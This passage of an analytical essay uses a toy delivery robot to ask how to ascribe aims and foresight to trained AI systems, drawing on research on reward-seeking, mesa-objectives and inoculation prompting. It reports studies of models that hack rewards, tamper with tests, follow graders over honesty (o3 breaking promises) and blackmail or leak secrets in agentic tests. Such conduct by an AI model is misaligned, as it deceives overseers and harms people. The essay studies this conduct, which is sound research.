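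Training differs from human learning in how it uses memory. A person can remember the day a door opened unexpectedly and draw a new conclusion from it years later. The simple program discards the episode after the update and keeps only a slightly stronger tendency to shove. Some programs store old episodes and train on them again, but they do this to make further updates rather than to think about what happened.

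Training also has no foresight unless somebody adds a part that predicts. The robot has to shove a worker before the return can make shoving more common. If an untrained network shoved in one of every thousand episodes, the first shove would take about a thousand episodes on average, and by then the network might have settled on the long route. A person could work out in advance that moving the worker would open the door. Adding a critic helps only a little, because a critic predicts returns and need not predict doors or crates. Gradient descent is therefore like learning in that it changes an individual, but in its simplest form it has no more foresight than evolution.

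### Functions that come from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. On its account, a system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a firm uses to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function.

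On this account, a component can have a function even if nobody knows how it works. Ancient Roman concrete is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the minerals would still have the function of forming the structures. This answers an objection by Hurshman, who argued that the components of opaque networks cannot get functions from engineers' intentions because the engineers have no beliefs about those components.

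The proposal is about what the internal states of AI systems represent. Like a theory based on history, it allows for malfunctions and for states that misrepresent the world. Its main advantage is that it fits what researchers usually want to know about a network, which is how the network's parts help or hinder the job people now use it for.

The result for the robot depends on how we describe that job. If the firm uses the robot to deliver parcels quickly, the part of the network that triggers the shove has the function of clearing the sensor, even if nobody at the firm wanted workers shoved. If the firm uses it to deliver parcels without hurting anyone, the same part is malfunctioning. If a new owner used the robot to force people out of a corridor, the shove would have the function of removing people, although training selected it for opening doors.

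The sale could not change an intention that explains why the network shoves, because the frozen network would respond to the same worker in the same way before and after it. Deployment functions help to decide whether a robot is faulty, but the intentions behind them belong to its designers, owners and users. Functions fixed by history have a similar limit. History can explain how a network got its present rule, but that rule produces the shoves, so two networks with identical parameters would shove the same workers even if their engineers had trained them for different purposes.

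### Which marks of intention selection has

Selection by training is sensitive to consequences, which is one important mark of intention. Shoving became common because of its results, and would not have if they had been worse. Training can also trade one consequence against another. With a penalty of only 0.05 for a fallen crate, it would still favour full speed, much as a person might accept minor damage to save time.

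But the program doesn't represent the consequences it is sensitive to. Suppose the robot could also reach its destination by a harmless detour of 12 steps. This would earn 0.40, the same as shoving the worker and then slowing down for the crate. The program would give both episodes the same weight, and nothing in it would record that the robot had knocked a man over in only one of them.

Selection also has no counterpart to a failed attempt. Fodor mocks the comparison with Mother Nature by asking whether she could intend to select for something and fail, and whether such failures depress her. If shoving had never opened the door, training could not have selected shoving for opening it. But if a person shoves the door because they mistakenly believe this will open it, opening it is still the purpose of the shove.

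The training program also lacks a commitment to opening the door, so when the sensor jams, it makes shoving less probable instead of searching for other means or rejecting options that would get in the way. The reward rule stays the same from one update to the next only because nobody edits it.

Dennett could reply that these are differences of degree, and that human intentions also grew out of a process without foresight. Even if he is right, the differences matter to an investigator, who will reasonably expect, on hearing that training intended the shove, that something in training anticipated the open door. Treating the network and its training as one system doesn't help if neither part represents the door's opening in advance. If the network represents it and acts on that representation, the intention is the network's own, and training only explains how it came about. Without evidence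 of such a representation, it is more accurate to say that training selected the shove because it opened the door than that training intended the shove.

Selection by training resembles intention least when it comes to side effects. Oblique intention requires foresight, but selection works the same way whether or not anyone expected a side effect, such as a crate falling.

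## Inferring a network's aims from what it was rewarded for

The robot's returns explain why its network came to shove workers. Training rewarded nothing but high returns, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this doesn't imply the network wants them, and that a network trained on rewards will probably not aim mainly at reward.

### What a reward changes

Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one of them. Suppose the robot's training program counts a delivery whenever a scanner reads a parcel label. A hand scanner and a pile of spare labels lie four steps from the start, in a corner the robot never visited in training. Scanning a spare label would earn 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.80 without any delivery, while shoving the worker and delivering the parcel earns 0.50. A reward optimiser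 that knew about the labels would scan one.

On Turner's account, a reward only changes the parameters so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If the robot never scans a spare label in training, no update makes scanning more likely, however high the return would have been. In his own example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to the binning, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The AI may later learn what the button does, but thoughts about the button didn't produce the earlier rewards, so those rewards didn't train it to press the button itself. Turner proposes the term "cognition-updater" because he thinks "reward" misleadingly suggests something pleasant that anyone would want.

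Turner argues that networks need not seek reward just because training selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies a high reward. In the robot's training, the highest returns came with an open door, an empty sensor and a parcel at its destination, so a network could have come to aim at any of these, or at nothing.

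Some theorems show that reward-based learning ends with the best possible policy if the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He also argues that an intelligent AI that cared about tidiness would avoid the button, because pressing it would train the AI to care about button presses instead. This second argument applies only to an AI that already has aims and can foresee its own training, so it has no bearing on networks A and B. The simpler point about unvisited corners is enough for them.

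### Reasons to expect reward-seeking anyway

A commenter on the essay replied that if a network understands its situation well, "do what I expect to score well" will get more reward than "try to complete the task" wherever the two differ, so gradient descent should favour the former. The network wouldn't need to happen to find a pile of spare labels, because rewards and tasks differ slightly in almost all training.

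Suppose the robot's scanner misses one label in five unless the robot holds the parcel still for an extra step. A robot that shoves the worker and drops the parcel at once gets 0.50 when the scanner works and −0.50 when it doesn't, averaging 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30. A robot that waits takes 11 steps and earns 0.45. Training will therefore make waiting common, though waiting does nothing for the customer. But the network could learn to wait as a habit, just as it could learn to shove, so the reply shows that training adapts behaviour to the scoring, not that the network wants a high score.

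The method of training also matters. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, records an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of methods. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits his essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent, is explicitly a reward maximiser. A practical system could use a world model to predict the return from each route and take the route with the highest. It would then choose actions for their predicted reward, which may differ from the reward it would get. If it had learned to predict reward only from real deliveries, it might expect none for scanning a spare label.

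Variety in training may also favour reward-seeking. If a system trains equally often on 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one of them is reinforced in at most 1% of episodes, while a habit of working out what the scoring program checks could help in all of them. Turner mentions this possibility, but adds that broad training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post with a toy model of how reward-seeking emerges, makes a similar argument, provided that what a system learns in one setting transfers to others. The commenter adds that thinking about reward might help a system discover better strategies, so the habit could improve quickly even if it started out useless. The delivery robot has only one task, so reward-seeking would get little of the advantage that comes from variety.

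The most important difference may be what a network knows before anyone rewards it. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, some of which discusses rewards, tests and graders. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood that such a model could think about reward from the start of reward-based training, and that training on human ratings may well strengthen those thoughts. He now treats the question as empirical. His original argument remains strong for networks A and B, which have no concept of a score, but is much weaker for a language model that steers the robot.

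### Training objectives and learned objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, had already distinguished between what training optimises a system for and what the system itself optimises for. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The designer of a bottle cap searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything.

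Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through possible parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call its objective the base objective, which for the robot is the expected return. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network's own objective the mesa-objective, from the Greek word for "below". Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever objective led to good scores in training.

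A network's aim can differ from what it was rewarded for without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same rewards. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may skilfully go to the red objects instead. Agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun were a later, real example of this kind of failure, though nobody had shown that they carried out any internal search.

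Networks A and B apply a rule to what the camera shows rather than optimising, so in this framework they have no mesa-objective, and it makes no sense to ask whether theirs matches the reward. An observer can still find an objective that fits their behaviour, which Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. But for a system that doesn't optimise, this objective may trivially score 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else, and a bottle cap would satisfy an objective like that too.

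A network that doesn't search may still have aims. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but admit it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. If a network shoves a door because it expects the door to open, it directly intends to open it, but by their definition it has no mesa-objective unless it also compares the shove with alternatives. The Sokoban network, which learned something like a search, fits their definition better.

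If a frozen network has a mesa-objective, that objective guides its behaviour in new conditions. The base objective now influences that behaviour only through the parameters it helped to shape.

### The same answers under different instructions

The same approved answers can teach a model different things, depending on the instructions that came with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems. Each problem included one test that the program had to pass, and each answer cheated by writing the expected result directly into the code. After training, the researchers gave the model new problems and ran its programs on a visible test of the same kind and on two hidden tests. They counted a program as a cheat if it passed the visible test but failed the hidden ones.

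A model trained on problems whose answers were all cheats learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the training with the same answers but added a request to cheat, such as an instruction that the code should work only on the provided test. Without this request, the new model cheated less than the first and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four requests they tried, it even did better than before training.

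Similar effects appeared in other experiments. In one dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. When the training instructions told the model to give such reviews a higher score, it relied less on ambiance afterwards. In another experiment, the model learned to praise users who had solved a maths problem. Training it with the instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. An investigator would therefore need to know the exact wording of the training prompts.

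Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a request for the unwanted behaviour leaves training with less to change. The arithmetic of an update shows how this could work. Suppose a model is choosing between a cheat and an honest answer, p is the probability of the cheat, and z is the model's score for the cheat relative to the honest answer. If we train the model on the cheat, the pressure to raise z is

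∂ log p / ∂z = 1 − p

If the model would cheat with probability p = 0.1 without being asked, the pressure is 0.9, but a request to cheat that raises p to 0.9 lowers the pressure to 0.1. The model can then give the approved answer by following instructions, which it could already do, so training pushes it less toward cheating by default.

This explanation fits most of the results in Wichers and colleagues' experiments. The requests that best brought out the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent it best afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. The explanation fits the Qwen experiment less well, because none of the requests made that model cheat before training, but they still reduced its cheating after training.

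These experiments used fixed answers rather than rewards. MacDiarmid and other researchers at Anthropic studied rewards in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the developers didn't intend, such as tampering with tests. The study found that rewarding unintended behaviour can lead to misconduct beyond the rewarded tasks. It also used prompts that requested the behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that such prompts can partly prevent the spread by reducing the conflict between what developers intend and what they reward. On this account, a model may learn to put the score above its developers' wishes when it exploits a test against those wishes, but not when they asked it to exploit the test.

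*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites research in which the technique only partly prevented reward hacking in reward-based training, and other work that attributes part of the effect to training with any fixed prompt. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C# code, worked much worse than requests to cheat, so the meaning of the request seems to matter too.

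Tan and colleagues warn that the unwanted tendency may also survive and appear when something in the prompt triggers it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misconduct in this way. If engineers had paired every shove in training with the instruction "clear the doorway", the robot might later shove only when a prompt resembled that instruction. An investigator who tested the robot only with ordinary prompts would miss the tendency.

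### Models that reason about their graders

The program that scores a language model's answers during training is often called a grader. A model that aims to satisfy the grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader.

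They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of the same model on them. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. If the documents had described only the grader, a helpful model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing. The measure of reward-seeking for a style X is

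gap = (rate of X if the grader prefers X and users don't) − (rate of X if users prefer X and the grader doesn't)

The gap is negative for a model that follows users, positive for one that follows the grader, and zero for one that ignores both.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in its reward-based training, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents for this test set completing the task against honesty and replaced users with OpenAI's leadership.

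| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on the grader's apparent preferences. The model's tendency to adopt the grader's preferred style also grew during training across 14 sets of coding tasks. When the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in conflict, the gaps changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders rather than to anyone in authority.

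The same measure also distinguished models that tampered with tests because of how other researchers had trained them. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that tampered. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned tampering, so the models had probably learned something more general than a particular trick.

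This is good evidence against the view that language models never act for the sake of reward. It is less clear how far it generalises, because the trend over training comes from a single run. Training a model on fictional documents may also change more than its beliefs about the grader. To check the method, the researchers built models meant to please a known authority. The measure usually identified the right authority, but a model built to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measure, which is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader. Such biases matter less when we compare an early and a late version of the same model on the same documents.

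There is more direct evidence that models think about their graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that o3 increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or overseen as its reward-based training went on. In tests designed to elicit such reasoning, Højmark and colleagues found it in 30–32% of transcripts from two o3 versions. In one selected example, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the task showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was therefore using that representation, whether or not it wrote about the grader.

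Thinking about a grader doesn't by itself reveal an aim. A student may ask what an exam covers because she wants the mark, because she wants a job that requires the mark, or because the question on the paper is ambiguous. The LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* disputes whether OpenAI's published transcripts show metagaming at all. It also quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's caveat that it may be hard to tell whether such reasoning is directed at reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't settle this either, since a model would follow the grader in either case.

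### From a training record to an aim

A training record is consistent with any aim that would have led to the rewarded behaviour during training, but it does exclude some aims. For example, if the robot had cared above all about not touching people, and had known how to avoid it, it would have taken the long route for a return of 0.20, and further training would have worked against that preference. Tests in new conditions can narrow the remaining candidates, as they did for networks A and B.

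Suppose a language model controls the robot and knows about the spare labels and the hand scanner. The investigator first lets it choose freely, then convinces it that nobody will retrain it or look at its scores again, though the scanner will keep recording them.

| Candidate | Spare labels within reach | The same, with no further training or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the parcel delivered | Delivers the parcel | Delivers the parcel |
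| Wants a high score for its own sake | Scans a spare label | Scans a spare label |
| Wants a high score to avoid retraining | Scans a spare label | Has no reason to scan one |
| Has only a habit of delivering | Delivers the parcel | Delivers the parcel |

The table can't distinguish a habit of delivering from a desire to deliver. The box on the sensor and the barred door are better tests for that. Some candidates are also more likely than others to begin with. A network with one task and no knowledge of scores probably has a habit. A language model that trained against many graders is worth checking more carefully for reward-seeking.

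Skipping this narrowing leads to several mistakes. People often assume that the network has its designers' goal. The robot's engineers may have wanted deliveries without injuries, but their reward had no term for injury, so training did not push the network to avoid injuries. Others assume that the network must want the reward, 1 − 0.05n, to be as high as possible, although networks A and B never receive that number. People often make the same mistake with the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A language model's loss falls when it predicts the next word well, but it doesn't follow that the model wants to predict well. If it did, we might expect it to steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict, such as endless repetition.

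Reward doesn't have to be a network's aim, but it is just as wrong to conclude from this that the network can't be seeking reward. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a network isn't seeking reward when the grader rewards that behaviour. The late version of o3 would have seemed fairly honest to a developer who tested it only when it believed the grader valued honesty.

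## Deciding who foresees a side effect

The robot might shove the first worker because of a wish for quick deliveries, a high score or even an empty doorway, but none of these aims requires the crate to fall on the second worker. Anyone who intended the fall probably intended it obliquely, which requires foreseeing it. The network, the training process and the developers differ in what they can foresee.

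### A formal test for the crate

We can write Ashton's definition in symbols. An agent that takes an action a and directly intends an outcome G also obliquely intends a separate outcome F if, for the threshold C,

P(F | a) > C  or  P(F | a and G) > C

Here P is the agent's own estimate.

Suppose the robot directly intends to get through the door and sets off to shove a worker at full speed. The crate can fall only if the robot gets through. The table uses a threshold of 0.95.

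| Robot's estimate that the shove will work | Robot's estimate that the crate falls if it gets through | P(F given a) | P(F given a and G) | Obliquely intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.70 | No |

In the second row, the robot expects the worker to stand firm more often than not, so it doesn't expect the crate to fall. But it can't succeed without toppling the crate, so under the second condition the fall is obliquely intended, like the deaths from the badly made bomb. In the third row, the robot takes a known risk, which may be reckless.

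The definition doesn't use the agent's utility function. Ashton expects this to make oblique intention easier to establish than direct intention, because a court would not have to identify the algorithm's aim. It would only have to check that the side effect was neither the aim nor its opposite. For example, a robot that slowed down to keep the crate upright but knocked it over anyway would not obliquely intend the fall. But the court would still have to identify the aim whenever it relied on the second condition, as in the second row.

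Networks A and B fail the test if they directly intend nothing or have no estimate P. Ashton holds that an algorithm can intend something only if it has its own causal model for predicting the results of its actions. A court also needs an accurate model for comparison, to distinguish what the algorithm foresaw from what it should have foreseen.

### What a capable network has to know

Investigators might try to establish foresight from what a network can do, without finding predictions inside it. Richens and Everitt's theorem about adaptable systems looks promising for this, because its proof reconstructs a causal model from a system's choices alone, provided that the system receives information about which change in its environment has occurred.

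A simple case shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose the robot can take the long route for 0.20 or try the short route without shoving anyone, which earns 0.60 if the door is open and −1.00 if it is shut. The short route is better if the door is open more than 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 0.60 − 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.20. We now tell the robot that somebody will prop the door open on a random fraction q of its trips and leave it alone on the rest. If the robot switches to the short route when q reaches 0.5, and p is how often it expects the door to be open otherwise, then

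0.5 + 0.5p = 0.75, so p = 0.5

The proof uses many switching points like this one to work out which variables affect which others, and how strongly. This gives the exact model if the system always makes the best choice, and an approximate one, which may leave out weak causal links, if its choices are slightly worse.

The guarantee covers only variables that affect the system's utility, directly or through other variables. The crate isn't one of them, because the reward contains no term for it. If we tell the robot that somebody has bolted the crate to the wall, its best choice stays the same, so there is no switching point to learn from. The robot could choose perfectly under every change to the door, the sensor and the crate without any information about when the crate falls. The theorem therefore can't show that a system, however capable, foresees a pure side effect.

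Richens and Everitt also assume that a system's decision does not affect its utility by changing its surroundings, which holds when a classifier labels a picture. The shove increases the robot's utility by opening the door, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot must know about the door either. They expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

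If it does extend, even a small penalty for knocking over the crate would affect the robot's decisions between options with similar rewards. Suppose the developers subtract 0.05 when the crate falls. Full speed then earns 0.45 and slowing down earns 0.40, so the robot still knocks the crate over. But the penalty should affect its choice between shoving and the long route. Suppose we tell the robot the probability that the sensor is working. If it ignores the crate, it should prefer shoving when that probability is above 0.80. If it takes the penalty into account, it should require about 0.83. When we tell it that the crate is bolted down, the threshold should return to 0.80.

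A robot that passed this test would have information about the crate and knock it over anyway, as we would expect of a system with oblique intention. Developers who penalize a harm too lightly may therefore produce a robot that keeps track of it. If they leave the harm out altogether, the robot may never represent it, and the developers' greater carelessness then makes the network look more innocent.

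### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem does cover side effects, but only for more versatile systems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many different goals on request, including goals that take several steps. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, an agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy would. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, and the error is at most

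√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals. We could ask a versatile robot to drive past the crate 20 times and have somebody put the crate back after each pass. The robot first presses one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, its goal is for the crate to fall at most k times, and if it presses the right button, its goal is for the crate to fall more than k times. A robot that expects the crate to fall on 90% of passes should choose the right button when k is 17 and the left button when k is 18.

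This works for the crate because "the crate has fallen" is a state like any other, and a sufficiently general agent must be able to pursue goals that involve it. The delivery robot has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem is more likely to apply to a language model that can follow many kinds of instructions about crates, even if its current instructions mention only parcels.

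Even a versatile agent may know little about rare accidents. If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of 0.9 is at most about 0.045. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error could be as large as about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the next step need not learn a model. The mathematical conditions seem stricter than necessary in practice, though. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

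*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't observe everything around them. In the second case, an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals are stated in terms of what the agent observes, it no longer needs to know the underlying world to perform perfectly. A robot whose camera points forwards could carry out every instruction about what it sees without learning that crates fall behind it. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if delays were penalized, so it might not apply to the delivery robot, which loses 0.05 for every step.

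Some developers deliberately build a world model into a system, but the system may still fail to predict the fall. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

An agent can also have information without using it. Richens and colleagues don't claim that an agent uses the model its choices contain, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. A person may know that a floor shakes when a heavy cart passes and that a crate is badly stacked, yet realise only afterwards that the crate was bound to fall. We might call that person careless, but they didn't foresee the fall. Even if the theorems showed that a network had the information it needed to predict the harm, investigators would still have to show that it made the prediction before it acted.

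### Harms stated in advance

A model would show most clearly that it predicted a harm by stating the harm before causing it. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of what its researchers call agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action to achieve its goals. According to VentureBeat, leading models resorted to blackmail in 65% to 96% of cases under conditions that included a conflict of goals. Models also leaked defence blueprints and, in extreme scenarios, took actions that could have led to someone's death.

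A blackmailer has to tell the victim what harm will follow if they refuse. But the threat is the blackmailer's means of getting its way, so stating the harm is better evidence about direct intention than about side effects. A leak could be more like the falling crate. If a model sent blueprints to a rival firm in return for something it wanted, the damage to its own firm would not serve its purpose, so a written remark by the model about that damage would be evidence of oblique intention.

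The settings were artificial, and a model may have treated them as fiction. If a model thinks an executive is fictional, it may predict that a leaked secret will ruin him without predicting harm to any real person. But Anthropic's later work on unspoken reasoning suggests that recognising a test can also make a model behave better. So we can't infer from the blackmail rates how often models would knowingly harm people in ordinary use, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

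Editing a model's written reasoning is less useful for side effects than for plans. A side effect that the robot doesn't care about gives it no reason to change its route, so it should drive on whether or not its reasoning includes "the crate will fall". Investigators need to look at another behaviour that depends on the prediction. They could restart the same frozen model just before it speeds up and ask where the crate will be in five seconds. If it nearly always answers "on the floor", it was able to predict the fall.

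If a model predicts a side effect when asked, that doesn't show that it made the prediction when it first acted, because the question may have prompted it. A sentence that the model wrote before acting, without anyone asking, is better evidence. But if that sentence was "The crate might fall", it suggests only that the model knew of a risk, while oblique intention requires the model to have regarded the fall as virtually certain.

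### Why the training process foresees nothing

In the simplest training method, we can show that the program has no information about the crate. Suppose we run the training twice in a simulator, with the same starting parameters and random numbers. The crate is always out of the robot's camera view, but it is loose in one run and bolted to the wall in the other. The network receives the same observations, takes the same actions and earns the same returns in both runs. The program therefore makes the same updates and produces identical networks, even though the robot knocks the crate onto a worker thousands of times in one run and never in the other.

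If the camera showed the crate falling, the updates might differ and the network might learn to predict the fall. But the network would be making that prediction, not the training process.

The training process can have an analogue of direct intention because that requires only sensitivity to results, and the program can respond to results after they occur. It has no analogue of oblique intention, which requires knowing about a side effect and letting it make no difference to the choice. Without that knowledge, the side effect is just a result that makes no difference to the choice, as are countless things that nobody intends.

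Ashton is more generous to reward-based methods that don't use a model of the world, and regards them as planning implicitly because expected rewards indicate how desirable later states are. But an expected reward measures how good a state is without specifying what will happen there. In Q-learning, driving through the open door has the same value whether or not the crate falls, so even if the program implicitly plans to drive through the door, it doesn't implicitly foresee the crate falling.

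The argument doesn't cover every method of training. Some systems train a policy inside a learned simulator, which may predict images as well as rewards. If the simulated camera shows the crate toppling, part of the training system has predicted the fall. The program still updates the policy using only the return, so the predicted fall plays no part in making the shove common. An investigator could reasonably say that the system contained a forecast of the harm, but it would be misleading to say that the training process knew about it and accepted it.

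### When developers foresee the harm

Developers may learn what happens to the crate by watching tests after they write the reward but before they release the robot, so it matters which of these acts we judge. Ashton describes a Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the going rate after a cryptocurrency exchange lost its market data. One firm's programmer had set the extreme price nine months earlier. The court considered what he knew when he wrote the program, because the program would always respond to the same input in the same way. The trades were valid because nobody had shown he knew that anyone accepting the price would be doing so by mistake.

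By that standard, the robot's developers might look innocent if we consider only the time when they wrote a reward for quick deliveries, because they may have had no idea then that the network would learn to shove people or that a crate would fall. But developers of a network that learns have more decisions to make after they write the program, including whether to release the network and whether to keep it running.

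Suppose in the final tests the robot shoves its way through the door at full speed 50 times, and the crate falls 49 times. The developers read the results and release the robot unchanged in the same building. They want quick deliveries and don't care about the crate, but they now expect it to fall on about 98% of such trips. If they also know that these trips will occur and that someone works beneath the crate, they foresee the injury as virtually certain. They could have prevented it by adding a penalty of more than 0.10 and retraining the network, which would have added two steps to each trip. On Ashton's definition, they obliquely intend the injury even if the network has no concept of a crate.

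The answer is less clear if the dangerous situation is rare. Suppose only one delivery in 100 injures someone. The developers can't foresee an injury on any particular trip, but the chance of at least one injury in 500 independent deliveries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Ashton notes that automation can make a bad outcome likely even if the risk each time is tiny. If we treat releasing the robot for 500 deliveries as a single act, the developers obliquely intend that somebody will be hurt.

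But the same calculation would apply to a careful bus company that knows one of its drivers will eventually have an accident. The formal definition can't distinguish the company from the robot's developers, because it uses only probabilities. Recklessness suits these cases better, because it also depends on whether the risk was reasonable. The bus company may have taken every sensible precaution, while the robot's developers let people get hurt to save two steps.

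Developers who never test the robot near the crate don't foresee the fall, though they may be negligent if a careful firm would have tested it there. Their position is worse if they skip the test because they suspect what it would show. Ashton explains that courts sometimes treat such wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, and cites cases where they did so against company officers who tried to protect themselves by delegating to subordinates. Leaving the details to a training program should not protect developers either if they deliberately avoid finding out what it has produced.

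In a large firm, one person may know about the crate while another releases the robot. A tester might foresee the injury and report the falls to a manager, who releases the robot without opening the report or foreseeing the injury. Adding the tester's knowledge to the manager's decision doesn't show that either of them obliquely intended the harm. To ascribe oblique intention to an individual, an investigator has to find someone who knew what would happen and still chose to release the robot or keep it running.

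## Classifying the harm once the bearer of intention is fixed

Two careful investigators could study the same robot and injured workers and still classify the harm differently. Terminal, instrumental and incidental harm are all defined relative to a goal, and the accounts of intention disagree about which system has one. An investigator therefore has to choose an account, and decide which system bears the intention, before classifying the harm.

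### One robot, several verdicts

In the table, "none" means that the bearer has no goal under that account, so the harm can't be a goal, a means to one or a side effect of pursuing one. For now, the shove counts as the harm to the first worker, whether or not it hurts him.

| Account | Bearer | The shove | The crate's fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Network A or B | None | None |
| Intentional stance | A network that fits the delivery profile everywhere | Instrumental | Incidental |
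| Planning theory | Network A or B | None | None |
| Causal test, guarantee visible beforehand | Frozen network A | Terminal | Incidental |
| Causal test, guarantee visible beforehand | Frozen network B | Instrumental | Incidental |
| Causal test, guarantee not visible beforehand | Frozen network A or B | None | None |
| Causal test | Network with its training process | Instrumental | Incidental |
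| Selection | Training process | None | None |
| Causal test | Developers when they write the reward | Incidental | Incidental |
| Causal test | Developers who release the robot after testing it | Instrumental | Incidental |

Under the intentional stance, networks A and B get the label "none" because a short rule predicts their behavior just as well. A network that fits the delivery profile everywhere might do exactly the same thing to the worker on the day of the accident, and its label would differ only because of how it behaves at other doors.

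On the planning theory, A and B get "none" because nobody has found a plan inside them. If someone found a plan to open the door, the entry for the shove would change to "instrumental".

The oddest result comes from the causal test, which gives the gravest label in the table to A, the cruder network, only because A ignores what its camera shows about the door. Adding one condition to A's rule would turn it into B and change the label from "terminal" to "instrumental". Neither label applies when the camera gives no advance sign that the worker will step aside, because both networks then shove him anyway.

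Retraining under the same guarantee stops the shoving, so the shove is instrumental for the network together with its training process. The row for selection describes the same training and returns, but its verdict is "none". The rows differ because the behavioural version of the causal test requires only sensitivity to results, while the verdict on selection also depends on whether something in the system represents those results. Anyone who thinks sensitivity to results is enough for intention can replace the two entries for selection with "instrumental" and "incidental".

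The verdict on the developers changes with what they know. When they wrote a reward for speed, they did not know that the network would shove anyone, so the shoving was a side effect. After reading the test results, they choose between this network and one that never shoves. If workers were certain to be off the sensor anyway, a network that never shoves would earn 0.60, more than the 0.50 from shoving. Developers who release the shoving network for its speed are therefore relying on the removal of workers, and by the causal test they intend it.

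The crate's fall is never terminal or instrumental, because no bearer in the table gains anything from it. It is incidental wherever the bearer has a goal, and an investigator should also note who, if anyone, foresaw it.

### Removing the worker and injuring him

Suppose the harm is a broken wrist rather than the shove itself. The causal test implies that the robot intends to remove the worker but not to injure him, so the injury, like a bruise or the fall of the crate, is incidental. The same applies to network A, whose apparent goal is an empty doorway.

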